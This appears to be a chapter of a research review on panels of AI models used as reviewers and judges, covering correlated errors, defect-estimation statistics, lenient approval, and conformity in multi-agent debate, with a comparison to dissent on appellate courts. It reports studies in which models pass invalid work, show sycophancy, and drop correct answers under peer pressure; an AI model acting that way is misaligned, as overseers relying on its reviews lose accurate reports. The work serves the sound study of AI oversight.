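The hardware reviews described earlier show that a panel's blind spots can be small. Mahmud's 12 models each judged a correct and a buggy version of 114 designs, and they missed the bug in 59 of the 1,368 buggy cases. All 12 failed on only one module, because its specification did not match the reference design. When misses are this rare and scattered, at least one reviewer in a large panel flags nearly every defect, and the panel's main weakness is false alarms.

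### Errors in unanimous decisions

Unanimous mistakes are common in some kinds of fact-checking. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made them false by changing a number or a name. Three small models then judged the claims without a reference text. The models tended to accept the same false claims, with a φ of 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names.

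Zhou and Lin then looked only at false claims that a stronger model could recognise, to keep impossible cases from inflating the result. The three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with an altered number, about three times the rate expected from independent errors. They unanimously accepted 3.1% of those with an altered name, about 18 times the expected rate. Shared errors can be much more common than independence would predict and still be rare, so a team needs both figures to judge how far to trust a unanimous pass.

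In a further test, the majority accepted 43% of the claims with an altered number. Checking every split vote against a trusted reference reduced this to 20%. All the remaining errors were unanimous, so no check triggered by disagreement could have caught them. When Zhou and Lin instead checked every claim that the majority had accepted, the rate fell to zero, with only 8% more calls to the models.

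The second policy never rechecked claims that the majority had rejected, so it accepted just 58% of true claims, compared with 76% under the first policy.

The checks used the same three models but gave them a reference text. This new information removed the shared errors, and a fourth or fifth opinion from memory might not have supplied it. Using larger models did not remove the errors. On 190 false scientific claims, the small models unanimously accepted 10, while larger models from the same families accepted 21. When the small models could read the relevant study's abstract, they unanimously accepted none.

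References help only with errors they contradict. A majority of the small models accepted 4 of 300 self-contradictory false claims without a reference and 42 with one.

### Who agrees with whom

A vote count is the same for every four-to-one split, regardless of which reviewers are on each side. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a three-judge example to argue that the pattern of agreement can carry more information than the count.

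Suppose half of all items are defective, and reviewers 2 and 3 flag an item that reviewer 1 passes. If the reviewers were independent, their individual rates would put the probability of a defect at 96.8%. But reviewers 2 and 3 almost never flag the same defective item. This combination of votes occurs on 0.48% of sound items and 0.02% of defective ones, so the true probability of a defect is 3.8%. The example is artificial, since reviewers 1 and 3 flag sound items more often than defective ones, but it proves that knowing every reviewer's exact catch rate and false-alarm rate is not enough to calculate the probability of a defect from their votes.

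In a second construction, each reviewer flags half of the defective items and half of the sound ones, so a single vote doesn't help identify defects. But the reviewers tend to vote together on defective items, with nearly all flagging or nearly all passing, while their votes scatter on sound items. With 20 reviewers, a 19–1 vote in either direction suggests a defect, and a 10–10 vote suggests sound work. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method using this pattern makes almost no errors once the panel is large enough. A method that assumes reviewers vote independently does no better than always guessing the more common answer.

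Their practical method estimates how strongly each pair of reviewers tends to vote together, using an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If those tendencies are the same for defective and sound items, the best rule is still a weighted vote that gives redundant reviewers less weight. If the tendencies differ, the rule also needs a term for each pair of votes. On three tasks with six models as reviewers, the more flexible version was right on 90%, 79% and 68% of items, compared with 80%, 69% and 60% for simple majority voting.

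These gains differ from Kohli's result that cleverer weighting hardly helps, possibly because the two studies used different tasks and the weighting methods that Kohli found stable ignore which reviewers err together. A method that did use these correlations reached 94.1% on one of Kohli's datasets, against 92.7% for majority vote, but fell below majority vote on another. The Ising model learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, and a team with a few dozen past reviews could not estimate the pairwise tendencies reliably.

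Knowing which company developed each model only partly replaces such estimates. In a later test of ten models, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that pairs from the same company were usually more dependent than pairs from different companies. On one task, however, the two DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent than the average pair from different companies.

### Estimating what every reviewer missed

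The overlap in the defects that different reviewers flag gives a rough idea of how many defects they all missed. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 real defects and reviewer B finds 15, of which 6 are the same. B found 6 of A's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 30%. If B's 15 defects are 30% of the total, the total is about 50. The two reviewers found 29 different defects between them, so about 21 remain hidden. In general, the estimated total is

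(number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

For small counts, statisticians often use Douglas Chapman's variant, which adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the formula, which yields 47 here.

A shared blind spot makes the estimate too low. Suppose the work contains another 30 defects that neither reviewer can recognise. A still finds 20 defects and B finds 15, with 6 in common, so the estimate stays at 50 although the true total is 80. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, but by less. When both reviewers find mainly the easy defects, their overlap is large, and each appears to catch a larger share of the defects than it really does.

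Song's 150 planted errors provide a known total for checking the method. The Claude review found 56 of them and the GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total. Since the two reviews found 85 distinct errors between them, that estimate implies about 17 hidden errors, but the actual number was 65. For the two Claude reviews, the estimated total would be between 71 and 77, about half the true number.

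Both models found some types of error far more easily than others, which helps explain the shortfall. Across Song's runs, Claude found 48% of factual errors but only 19% of cases where a needed function was missing, and GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. A program decided which findings matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

The estimate can also be too high. A security specialist and a documentation specialist may share no findings, and the formula then has no finite answer. Counting false alarms as defects also inflates the estimate, because two reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm. The inputs should therefore be confirmed defects from reviewers with the same job. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the formula needs only the numbers of defects found by the first inspector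 alone, by the second alone and by both. A team can add up these counts over many items.

With more than two reviewers, the number of defects that drew exactly one flag becomes the main clue. Many such defects suggest that others drew none. One estimator, due to the statistician Anne Chao, puts the number of hidden defects at about

((n − 1) / n) × (defects with one flag)² / (2 × defects with two flags)

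In the earlier panel of five independent reviewers, 297 defects received one flag and 198 received two. The formula gives 178 hidden defects, which is correct. With the shared blind spot, 137 defects received one flag and 130 received two. The formula then gives 58 hidden defects, but there were actually 323. Correlation reduced the number of defects with one flag, so the panel looks more thorough even though it missed more defects.

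Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the 1990s to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. The early work by Eick and colleagues covered 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. Later comparisons also relied on fairly small datasets. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that capture–recapture estimates were more accurate than those from fitting a curve to the defect counts, but required at least four inspectors.

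Later versions of the method allow reviewers to differ in skill, defects to differ in difficulty, or both. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review that rated three such estimators among the most effective in software engineering. Two of them allow for differences in difficulty. None can count defects that every reviewer is certain to miss, so when the reviewers are similar AI models, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum.

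### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A team can also estimate how reliable each reviewer is without correct answers to compare the votes with, using a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. The method first treats the majority's verdict on each item as provisionally correct and estimates each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate from those verdicts. It then uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each item is defective, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

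In a simple case with three reviewers, disagreement alone can reveal each one's accuracy. Suppose each reviewer is as accurate on defective items as on sound ones, does better than chance, and errs independently of the others. For any pair, let the *excess agreement* be twice the share of items on which they agree, minus 1. It equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are the two reviewers' accuracies. The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies.

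Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The excess agreements are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For A, (2p − 1)² equals 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so p is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

If the true accuracies are unchanged but B and C share enough mistakes to agree on 80% of items (a φ of about 0.5), the calculation gives 97% for B, 82% for C and 75% for A. The best reviewer, A, appears to be the worst because the method counts B and C's shared errors as evidence that both are right. Weighting the reviewers by these estimates would further reduce the influence of the only one able to correct the other two.

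The full Dawid–Skene method allows different error rates for defective and sound items, but it still assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer. In Kohli's tests, it scored 70.7% on MNLI, below majority vote's 72.0%, and 89.5% on the dataset with two hypotheses, above majority vote's 88.7%.

Logical-consistency tests don't assume that reviewers err independently. If one reviewer passes an item and another flags it, one of them must be wrong, provided that the item has a single correct verdict. Two reviewers who disagree on 20% of items must therefore have error rates that add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. Such a test can prove that a reviewer falls short of a required accuracy but not that one meets it, because the two reviewers could be wrong together on any share of the other 80%. Setting an upper limit on their error rates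 requires outside evidence, such as a sample of unanimous passes checked by other means.

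## Why AI reviewers agree too readily

Five AI models might all pass defective code for reasons other than a shared blind spot. Each model may be lenient and approve nearly everything, even when it votes alone. Or, in a system that shows the models one another's verdicts before they vote, the one that had spotted the defect may switch to the majority's side.

### Lenient reviewers

The catch rate of 25% and false-alarm rate of 4% in the earlier examples come from Jain and colleagues, who studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote comments explaining the mistakes. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labeled all the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Some of the invalid comments gave wrong advice, and others referred to code that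 was not in the student's program.

Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hides this weakness, because a model that accepted every comment would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%), but it also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). A rejection from Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore multiplies the odds that a comment is invalid by only about 3, compared with about 6 for a typical model in the group.

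Jain and colleagues measured this leniency but did not test what causes it. Training is one possible cause. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings of their answers, and *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) cites research that attributes sycophancy to this method, because it rewards answers that raters approve of over answers that are correct. The link to reviewing is less direct, because a sycophantic model agrees with the person it is talking to, and a model reviewing someone else's work may not have anyone's opinion to agree with. Some reviewers are also too strict. Some of Mahmud's hardware reviewers rejected more than half of the correct designs, so a team has to measure its own models to find out whether they are too lenient or too strict.

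### Letting a minority reject

Majority voting does little to correct leniency. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected alone. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if a set number of models, fewer than a majority, flag it. With the threshold set at four models, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

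| Method | Invalid comments rejected | Valid comments accepted | Largest error in the estimated share of valid comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Typically under 25% | Typically over 96% | 17.6 points |
| Majority of 14 | 19.2% | – | 4.8 points |
| Veto by 4 of 14 | 30.9% | 95.5% | 2.8 points |
| Regression | – | – | 1.2 points |

If 14 reviewers each caught 25% of the invalid comments independently, a veto by four would reject 48% of them and a majority vote under 4%. The actual veto rejected fewer and the actual majority vote rejected more, because the flags were concentrated on certain comments. With independent reviewers, fewer than 2% of the invalid comments would have gone unflagged, but 26% did (a figure caption in the same paper gives 29%). Even a rule that rejected every comment with at least one flag would therefore have let about a quarter of the invalid ones through.

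The last column of the table concerns the share of each model's comments that is valid, which is different from catching defects. Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate that share so that a developer could decide which model to use. In such an estimate, misses and false alarms can cancel out. Among 10,000 comments, 750 of them invalid, the veto would pass 518 invalid comments and reject 416 valid ones. It would put the share of valid comments at 93.5%, only one point above the true 92.5%, even though it had missed most of the invalid ones. This cancellation doesn't help an engineer who has a single code change to judge.

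Missing votes also affect the comparison. The models left 9.7% of the comments without a usable verdict, often because their output broke the required format. Before the researchers repaired some of these gaps, the majority's largest error was 14.8 points. The veto's error hardly changed, since a missing vote does not count as a flag. However, Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that four was the best number, and a team that weighed misses and false alarms differently might have preferred another.

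A majority can also discard a correct objection in other kinds of review. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines panels of three models that checked claims against evidence that both supported and contradicted them. The models could report the conflict, but in 27 cases the panel chose one side. In 14 of these, all three models made the same mistake. In the other 13, one model declined to take a side and was outvoted two to one.

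### Correcting the total for leniency

The regression in the table treats leniency as something to measure and subtract. Let *g* be the share of comments that are valid, *s* a reviewer's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of comments that the reviewer passes is then

P = g × (1 − f) + (1 − g) × (1 − s)

The first term counts the valid comments that the reviewer correctly passes, and the second counts the invalid ones it misses. With g at 92.5%, s at 25% and f at 4%, the reviewer passes 94.4% of comments. Anyone who knows s and f can work backwards from that 94.4%:

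g = (P − 1 + s) / (s − f)

This gives 92.5% again. But s − f is only 0.21 here, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would shift the estimate by nearly five points. A lenient reviewer passes good and bad work at similar rates, so its pass rate is weak evidence of the work's quality.

Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting all the models at once. Fourteen models each judged comments written by 14 models, which gave 196 pass rates. A program used these rates to estimate 42 unknowns: g for each writer, and s and f for each reviewer. It also penalised estimates that differed from the human labels, most heavily for the catch rates. When the researchers supplied labels for five writers and tested the estimate on the sixth, the error averaged 1.2 points. With no labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points, because a high pass rate could equally be due to good work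 or lenient reviewers.

The method assumes that a reviewer is equally lenient towards every writer. Goel and colleagues found that models favour answers from models like themselves, which gives some reason to doubt this. The method also corrects only the total, so the engineer cannot use it to identify which passed items are defective.

### What changes when reviewers see each other's votes

In a typical multi-agent debate, each model first answers alone. The system then copies all the answers, usually with their reasons, into every model's next prompt. Each model answers again, and the cycle may repeat. The system counts only the final answers.

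A model's final pass may now reflect its own inspection, the other models' passes, or both. In the earlier panel of five independent reviewers, 2.3% of the unanimous passes were defective. If every lone dissenter switched to the majority, that share would rise to 5.0%. The vote would look more certain, but no reviewer would flag the 297 defects that only one had flagged before.

If dissenters switched only when they were wrong, discussion would remove the lone false alarms and keep the 297 real catches. Whether discussion improves a panel's decisions therefore depends on how often models give up correct objections compared with mistaken ones, and on how often a correct objection persuades the others.

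To find out when a model's answer changes, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates among three copies of a small open model. In cases where a copy changed its answer after reading the others, they interrupted it before it had written any reasoning and made it answer at once. Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when copies changed their answers after reconsidering without seeing any peers. Two other models showed the same difference, though it was smaller in Llama. Much of the reasoning that follows a change of vote may therefore elaborate a choice the model had already made, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the model rechecked the item.

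The copies were influenced by more than the number of peers who gave an answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasons had about twice as much influence as its bare answer. In all three models, a good track record had more influence than a professor's title. Models may therefore respond to an argument even when they do not test it.

### How often a correct model gives in

It is hard for a reviewer to be right when everyone else is wrong. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) put models in this position by adapting an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who seated volunteers among actors who all gave the same wrong answer. A model first completed a factual statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. If it was right, it then saw three scripted peers give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and had to answer again.

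When peers gave a wrong answer without reasons, Qwen3.5-4B switched to it from a correct answer 8% of the time. The rate was 25% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. A single wrong peer changed at most 10% of answers, but larger groups did not always have more influence. Gemma switched 25% of the time with three peers and only 8% with five.

When Ni and Zou replaced the model's own first answer in the transcript with a note that it had submitted one, the rate for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 8% to 89%. Batra and colleagues found that other models gave the same text more weight when it was labeled as their own earlier opinion. A system that shows a model the other reviewers' verdicts but not its own may therefore remove one of the few things that keep the model from dropping a correct objection.

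Ni and Zou also examined the internal activity of the models that switched to their peers' answer. To name Madrid, a model has to work out that the Sagrada Família is in Spain, though the transcript never mentions Spain. They used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity is leading towards. At the moment of the switch, the original country (or its equivalent in other questions) still ranked among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one did. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma, but only 3 in Llama. When the model's first answer was hidden, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models.

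This suggests that a model can vote with the majority while its internal activity still carries information that supports the other side. The vote count does not include that information. This does not prove that the models still "believed" their first answer, and Ni and Zou do not claim that they did.

### How often a correct minority wins

In real debates the peers are sometimes right, so a fair count has to include wrong answers corrected as well as right answers lost. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also separated the effect of peers from the effect of asking again. Five copies of GPT-4o answered exam questions, and on the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under several conditions. The copies changed 37% of their answers even when they saw no peer responses.

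Hao and colleagues then took the 3,277 answers that had survived this solo recheck and showed the copies their peers' answers. The copies adopted a peer's answer in 960 cases, or 29%. They switched from right to wrong in 295 of these, from wrong to right in 349, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest.

These totals understate how much peers helped, because about half of the copies with wrong answers had no correct peer to learn from. When at least one peer was right, the copies corrected 38% of their wrong answers. They gave up 20% of their right ones. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported the original answer, the figures were 33% and 24%. So the copies responded somewhat to which side was correct, but still gave up about a quarter of their correct answers.

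A lone correct peer had little influence. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a copy's four peers were right:

| Correct peers | Accuracy after seeing their answers |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

One correct peer raised accuracy by about 8 points, and a second raised it by another 47. The engineer's lone dissenter is like the single correct peer, so if her five models debated before voting, a correct flag would probably change few of the other four votes. The test used exam questions, though, and the result for code could differ.

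Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, found a larger benefit from debate. In 6,925 debates among three copies of the same model, 253 correct majorities became wrong. Stopping every debate after the first vote would have prevented 251 of these losses, but also 804 cases in which a wrong majority became right. In some of those 804 cases, all three copies may have started out wrong, so the correction may have come from further thought rather than from a correct minority. The risk also varied by model. Debate overturned none of the DeepSeek model's correct majorities, about 2% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an average of 25% across six Qwen models.

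Logic puzzles produced the largest gains. In Wu, Li and Li's *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), three models tried to work out which characters in a puzzle were lying. The group solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% afterwards. The main comparisons didn't test models that thought again without peers, so extra thinking could explain part of the rise. Stronger models that began in a wrong majority ended up right about a third of the time (34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini). The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time in one team. An objection that can be checked step by step may persuade a capable model even when it comes from a minority.

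In the debates in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), however, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models that had kept a correct answer through the first round were also less able to keep it after the second. Whether debate helps or hurts overall therefore seems to depend on the models and the task.

In Batra and colleagues' experiments, debate reduced independence more consistently than it improved accuracy. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point over the first vote in two models, and the rise in the third was too small to distinguish from chance. But in all three models, unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than when copies reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When a two-to-one split ended in agreement, the group chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. After twelve rounds, three debating copies were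 equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent copies, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had reconsidered alone.

Debate can make the vote count less informative even where it makes the final answer slightly better. A panel that started at two to one and a panel that agreed from the start may both end at three to nothing. A team can tell them apart by storing each model's vote from before the discussion.

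Some dissent survives debate. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), models from three developers debated 1,754 questions for two rounds, and 686 ended in a two-to-one split. The dissenter was right in 175 of these, or 25.5%. The researchers also gave each model a different persona, such as an auditor who resists conformity, so more disagreements may have survived than would in an ordinary panel.

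### When the strict reviewer prevails

Influence between reviewers does not always make scores more lenient. In an unrelated paper also called *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same model as judges, telling one to be strict and the other to be lenient. The judges scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their own scores over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. The researchers repeated this with six models and compared the results with human scores.

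| Average difference from human scores | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge alone | −0.754 | −0.613 |
| Lenient judge alone | +0.086 | −0.057 |
| Midpoint of the two | −0.334 | −0.335 |
| After discussion | −0.589 | −0.454 |

If the judges had influenced each other equally, the result should have been near the midpoint. It was well below, so the strict judge had more influence than the lenient one. The scores were also further from the human scores than a single judge's were. Most of the effect disappeared when both judges had neutral instructions, which suggests that the roles, rather than the discussion itself, caused most of it.

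The instructions may explain part of the imbalance. For the essays, they allowed the strict judge to raise a score it had set too harshly, but required the lenient judge to lower any score it had given without evidence. The instructions for the summaries were more even, and the result fell only 0.12 below the midpoint, compared with 0.26 for the essays. The effect also varied by model. Gemma3-27B's essay scores stayed close to the human average throughout, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 3.08 to 2.45.

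This experiment suggests that if a team adds one strict reviewer to a lenient panel and lets them talk, the others may adopt the strict one's harshness along with its valid objections. Three flags after such a discussion could therefore amount to one reviewer's opinion. Adding the strict reviewer could also bring more defects to light, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would, since it measured scores for quality and did not plant any defects.

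### A model's silence and a judge's

A judge who disagrees may stay silent because dissenting takes time and can strain relations with colleagues, a tendency known as dissent aversion. A model has no career to protect, extra work to avoid or colleagues to offend, so its failure to object has other causes, the simplest of which is leniency. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that a human reviewer who is unsure about a change will usually say so, whereas a model may just approve it.

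Another cause is the other material in the prompt. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers with and without other people's opinions on the question, and the ratings changed. Showing the opinions made the peers' effect on answer quality look larger with some judges and smaller with others, so no single correction would work for all of them. The researchers recommend comparing ratings made with and without this context and reporting each judge's results separately.

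Such influence can occur without a debate. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier score can reach a later judge as a tag on revised work or as a label from a previous stage of the process. If the system shows each of the engineer's five models that an earlier check approved the change, their votes might not be independent, even if the models never exchange a message.

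This kind of silence is easier to investigate in a model than in a judge. An engineer can delete the other verdicts from a model's prompt and run the review again, but a judge who has met the rest of the panel can't decide the same case as if they hadn't. One rerun proves little, since Hao and colleagues' copies changed 37% of their answers on disputed questions without any peers. Comparing several runs with the other votes visible to several without them would show whether those votes made the difference.

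Discouraging models from changing their answers is a less promising remedy. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that discouraged models from adopting their peers' answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. It reduced both harmful and helpful changes, and they detected no gain in accuracy.

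## Why judges who disagree often do not dissent

A federal appeals judge who disagrees with both colleagues on a panel can publish a dissent or sign their opinion anyway. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) models this choice as a trade-off, in which a judge dissents when the expected gain in influence and reputation outweighs the effort of writing the dissent and the ill will it causes among colleagues.

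Writing a dissent is optional work on top of a judge's share of majority opinions. It also makes work for the author of the majority opinion, who often revises it to answer the criticism, may resent having to, and may be slower to join the dissenter's opinions in later cases. A dissent may weaken the ruling's influence and slightly raise the chance that the Supreme Court takes the case, but it can also backfire by drawing attention to the ruling. Some judges value stating their views enough to dissent often, especially if few colleagues share those views. Others, out of dissent aversion, sometimes vote with a majority they think is wrong.

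In the model, *d* is the share of disagreements in which a judge dissents. Epstein and colleagues work through a court with five Republican and seven Democratic appointees. A Republican appointee sits with two Democratic appointees in (7 × 6) / (11 × 10), or 38%, of cases. If Republican appointees prefer the conservative outcome in 70% of cases and Democratic appointees in 30%, the two groups disagree in 40%. If *d* is 25%, a Republican appointee dissents in 10% of the cases where they are outnumbered, or 3.8% of all the cases they hear. Democratic appointees, who are outnumbered less often, dissent in 1.8% of theirs.

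About 8% of this court's cases would have a dissent, but the judges would disagree in about 32%, so three in four disagreements would not appear in the votes. For real courts nobody knows d, because outsiders can't see the disagreements that judges keep to themselves. Epstein and colleagues therefore tested the model indirectly, by checking whether dissents are rarer where dissenting should burden judges more.

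### How often judges dissent

Dissent rates depend heavily on which decisions go into the denominator. The older figures below come from Epstein and colleagues, and the newer ones from Crouch (2026), *Federal Circuit Dissent Rates Collapse After Newman's Removal*, and the vote counts in Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*. The Federal Circuit is the appeals court that hears patent cases.

| Court and period | Denominator | Share with a dissent |
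|---|---|---|
| Courts of appeals, 1990–2007 | All cases decided on the merits | 2.6% |
| Courts of appeals, 1989–1991 | Sample of 1,025 published opinions | 7.8% |
| Federal Circuit, 2005–2022 | Precedential opinions | About 19% |
| Federal Circuit, 2024 | Precedential opinions | 6% |
| Supreme Court, 1952–2008 | All decided cases | 62% |
| Supreme Court, 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms | Sample of 446 cases | 58.8% |
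| Supreme Court, 2025–26 term | 57 argued cases | 56% |

Unpublished decisions account for much of the gap between the first two rows. In most courts such a decision can't serve as a precedent, so a judge has little reason to record a dissent from it. Unpublished decisions made up 85.9% of 24,318 decisions in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. If judges dissented in 7.8% of published decisions and in no others, the rate across all decisions would be about 1.1%.

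Part of the gap between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts comes from the number of judges. Suppose each of n judges independently favours one side with probability p, and a disagreement leads to a dissent with probability d. The chance of a dissent is then

d × (1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n)

With p at 70%, the part in brackets is 0.63 for three judges and 0.96 for nine, so the larger court would have a dissent in about one and a half times as many cases. When Epstein and colleagues gave the two parties' appointees different preferences, the ratio was about two. The actual ratio is seven or eight when the appeals figure is based on published opinions.

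The formula slightly understates the expected dissent rate on the larger court, because it applies d once per case even though four of nine justices can be in the minority. Letting each of them decide separately explains only part of the difference between the courts. The same willingness to dissent that produces dissents in 8% of three-judge cases would produce them in about 28% of nine-judge cases, less than half the Supreme Court's rate.

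Justices therefore seem more willing to dissent. Under the model, this may be because each writes only 8 to 10 majority opinions a year, compared with an average of 54 for an appeals judge. They probably disagree more often too. Vladeck points out in *The Court's Unanimity is Greatly Exaggerated* that the justices have chosen nearly all of their cases, and existing law does not settle many of them. The comparison can't separate greater willingness to dissent from more frequent disagreement.

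### Caseload, court size and diversity

Comparing the appeals courts is a fairer test. Across the twelve regional circuits from 1990 to 2006, Epstein and colleagues found that a 10% heavier caseload per judge was associated with about 7% fewer dissents, which would lower the average rate from 2.8% of cases to 2.6%. Dissents were also more common in circuits whose judges were further apart ideologically, and a 10% larger court had about 6.5% more dissents. The model predicts the effect of size because any two judges on a small court sit together more often, so each has more to lose from a quarrel.

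The division of the Fifth Circuit in the early 1980s looked like a natural experiment on court size. The court had 25 judges before it split into a Fifth Circuit with 13 and a new Eleventh Circuit with 12. The Fifth's dissent rate fell from 3.6% in 1971–1982 to 1.7% in 1983–2007, and the Eleventh's was also 1.7%.

That is weaker evidence for the prediction than it seems, because ten of the 25 judges had been appointed only in 1980. For most of the earlier period the court had about 15 judges, barely more than the 13 it ended up with. Meanwhile, caseloads rose sharply. When Epstein and colleagues put both factors into a regression, heavier caseloads went with fewer dissents, while the number of judges had no detectable effect. The split therefore supports the prediction about workload, but the prediction about court size rests on differences between circuits, which may have other causes.

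Supreme Court justices dissent far more than other judges, even though all nine sit together in every case and so should have the most to lose from ill will. This fits poorly with the idea that dissent damages relationships. Epstein and colleagues reply that a dissent causes little irritation when the other judges have time to answer it. They also observe that relations among the justices have been good in some periods and very poor in others, with no apparent link to the dissent rate. On a court with a light workload, dissent may do little damage to relationships.

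### What a dissent costs and what it gains

In the sample of published appeals opinions, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was not. That is a difference of 41%, although the introduction to *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* gives it as "about 20 percent". After Epstein and colleagues controlled for the circuit, its caseload, the type of case and whether the panel had reversed the lower court, majority opinions were still about 1,380 words longer when there was a dissent. None of these controls directly measures the difficulty of a case, which could lead to both long opinions and dissents.

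In argued cases in the Supreme Court sample, a single dissent was associated with about 1,000 more words in the majority opinion if that opinion mentioned the dissent. If it did not, the increase was 277 words, too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the assumption that a dissent burdens colleagues mainly because they feel obliged to answer it.

Dissenting brings judges little measurable reward. Of the 80 appeals court dissents in the sample, 72 received no citations from later opinions in the same circuit, and 75 received none from opinions in other circuits. The average dissent received 0.14 citations within its circuit, compared with 13 for the majority opinion in the same case. Supreme Court dissents did somewhat better, but in cases with one dissenting opinion, the Court's later opinions cited the majority 32 times as often as the dissent.

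Citations may miss some of a dissent's influence. England and Clark (2025), in *Minority Will?*, model a dissenter on a country's highest court who tries to influence how lower courts apply the ruling. The dissent spells out the ruling's limits, which gives lawyers and judges grounds for treating later cases differently. Justice William Brennan called this "damage control". A majority that expects lower courts to read the dissent may also write a different opinion. Neither effect requires a citation. But the model describes a top court, so it does not show that appeals judges' seldom-cited dissents have much hidden influence.

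### How one colleague changes the votes of the others

Judges' voting patterns change with who sits beside them, so they are not simply voting their own views. Researchers call this a panel effect. Pauline Kim's *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* (2009) analyses sex-discrimination cases from 1995 to 2002 and reports figures that Cass Sunstein and colleagues collected on affirmative action. The table gives the share of votes for the plaintiff in the discrimination cases and for upholding the programme in the affirmative-action cases.

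| Judge | Two colleagues | Sex discrimination | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | Both Republican appointees | 26.2% | 37% |
| Republican appointee | One of each | 37.7% | 49% |
| Republican appointee | Both Democratic appointees | 44.2% | 65% |
| Democratic appointee | Both Republican appointees | 41.5% | 61% |
| Democratic appointee | One of each | 51.5% | 80% |
| Democratic appointee | Both Democratic appointees | 78.5% | 82% |

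In the discrimination cases, a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees voted for the plaintiff slightly less often than a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees. When all three judges were appointees of the same party, Democratic and Republican appointees differed by 52 percentage points in how often they voted for the plaintiff. On mixed panels, the outnumbered judge's rate differed from the majority's by only 4 to 7 points.

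Judges in the majority also shifted their votes, although they already had enough to win. Democratic appointees supported the plaintiff 78.5% of the time on all-Democratic panels, but 51.5% when one of the three judges was a Republican appointee. The 78.5% figure comes from only 48 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 88%. Judges on one-party panels may also push each other further in the direction they already lean, in which case the 52-point gap exaggerates how differently the judges would vote alone.

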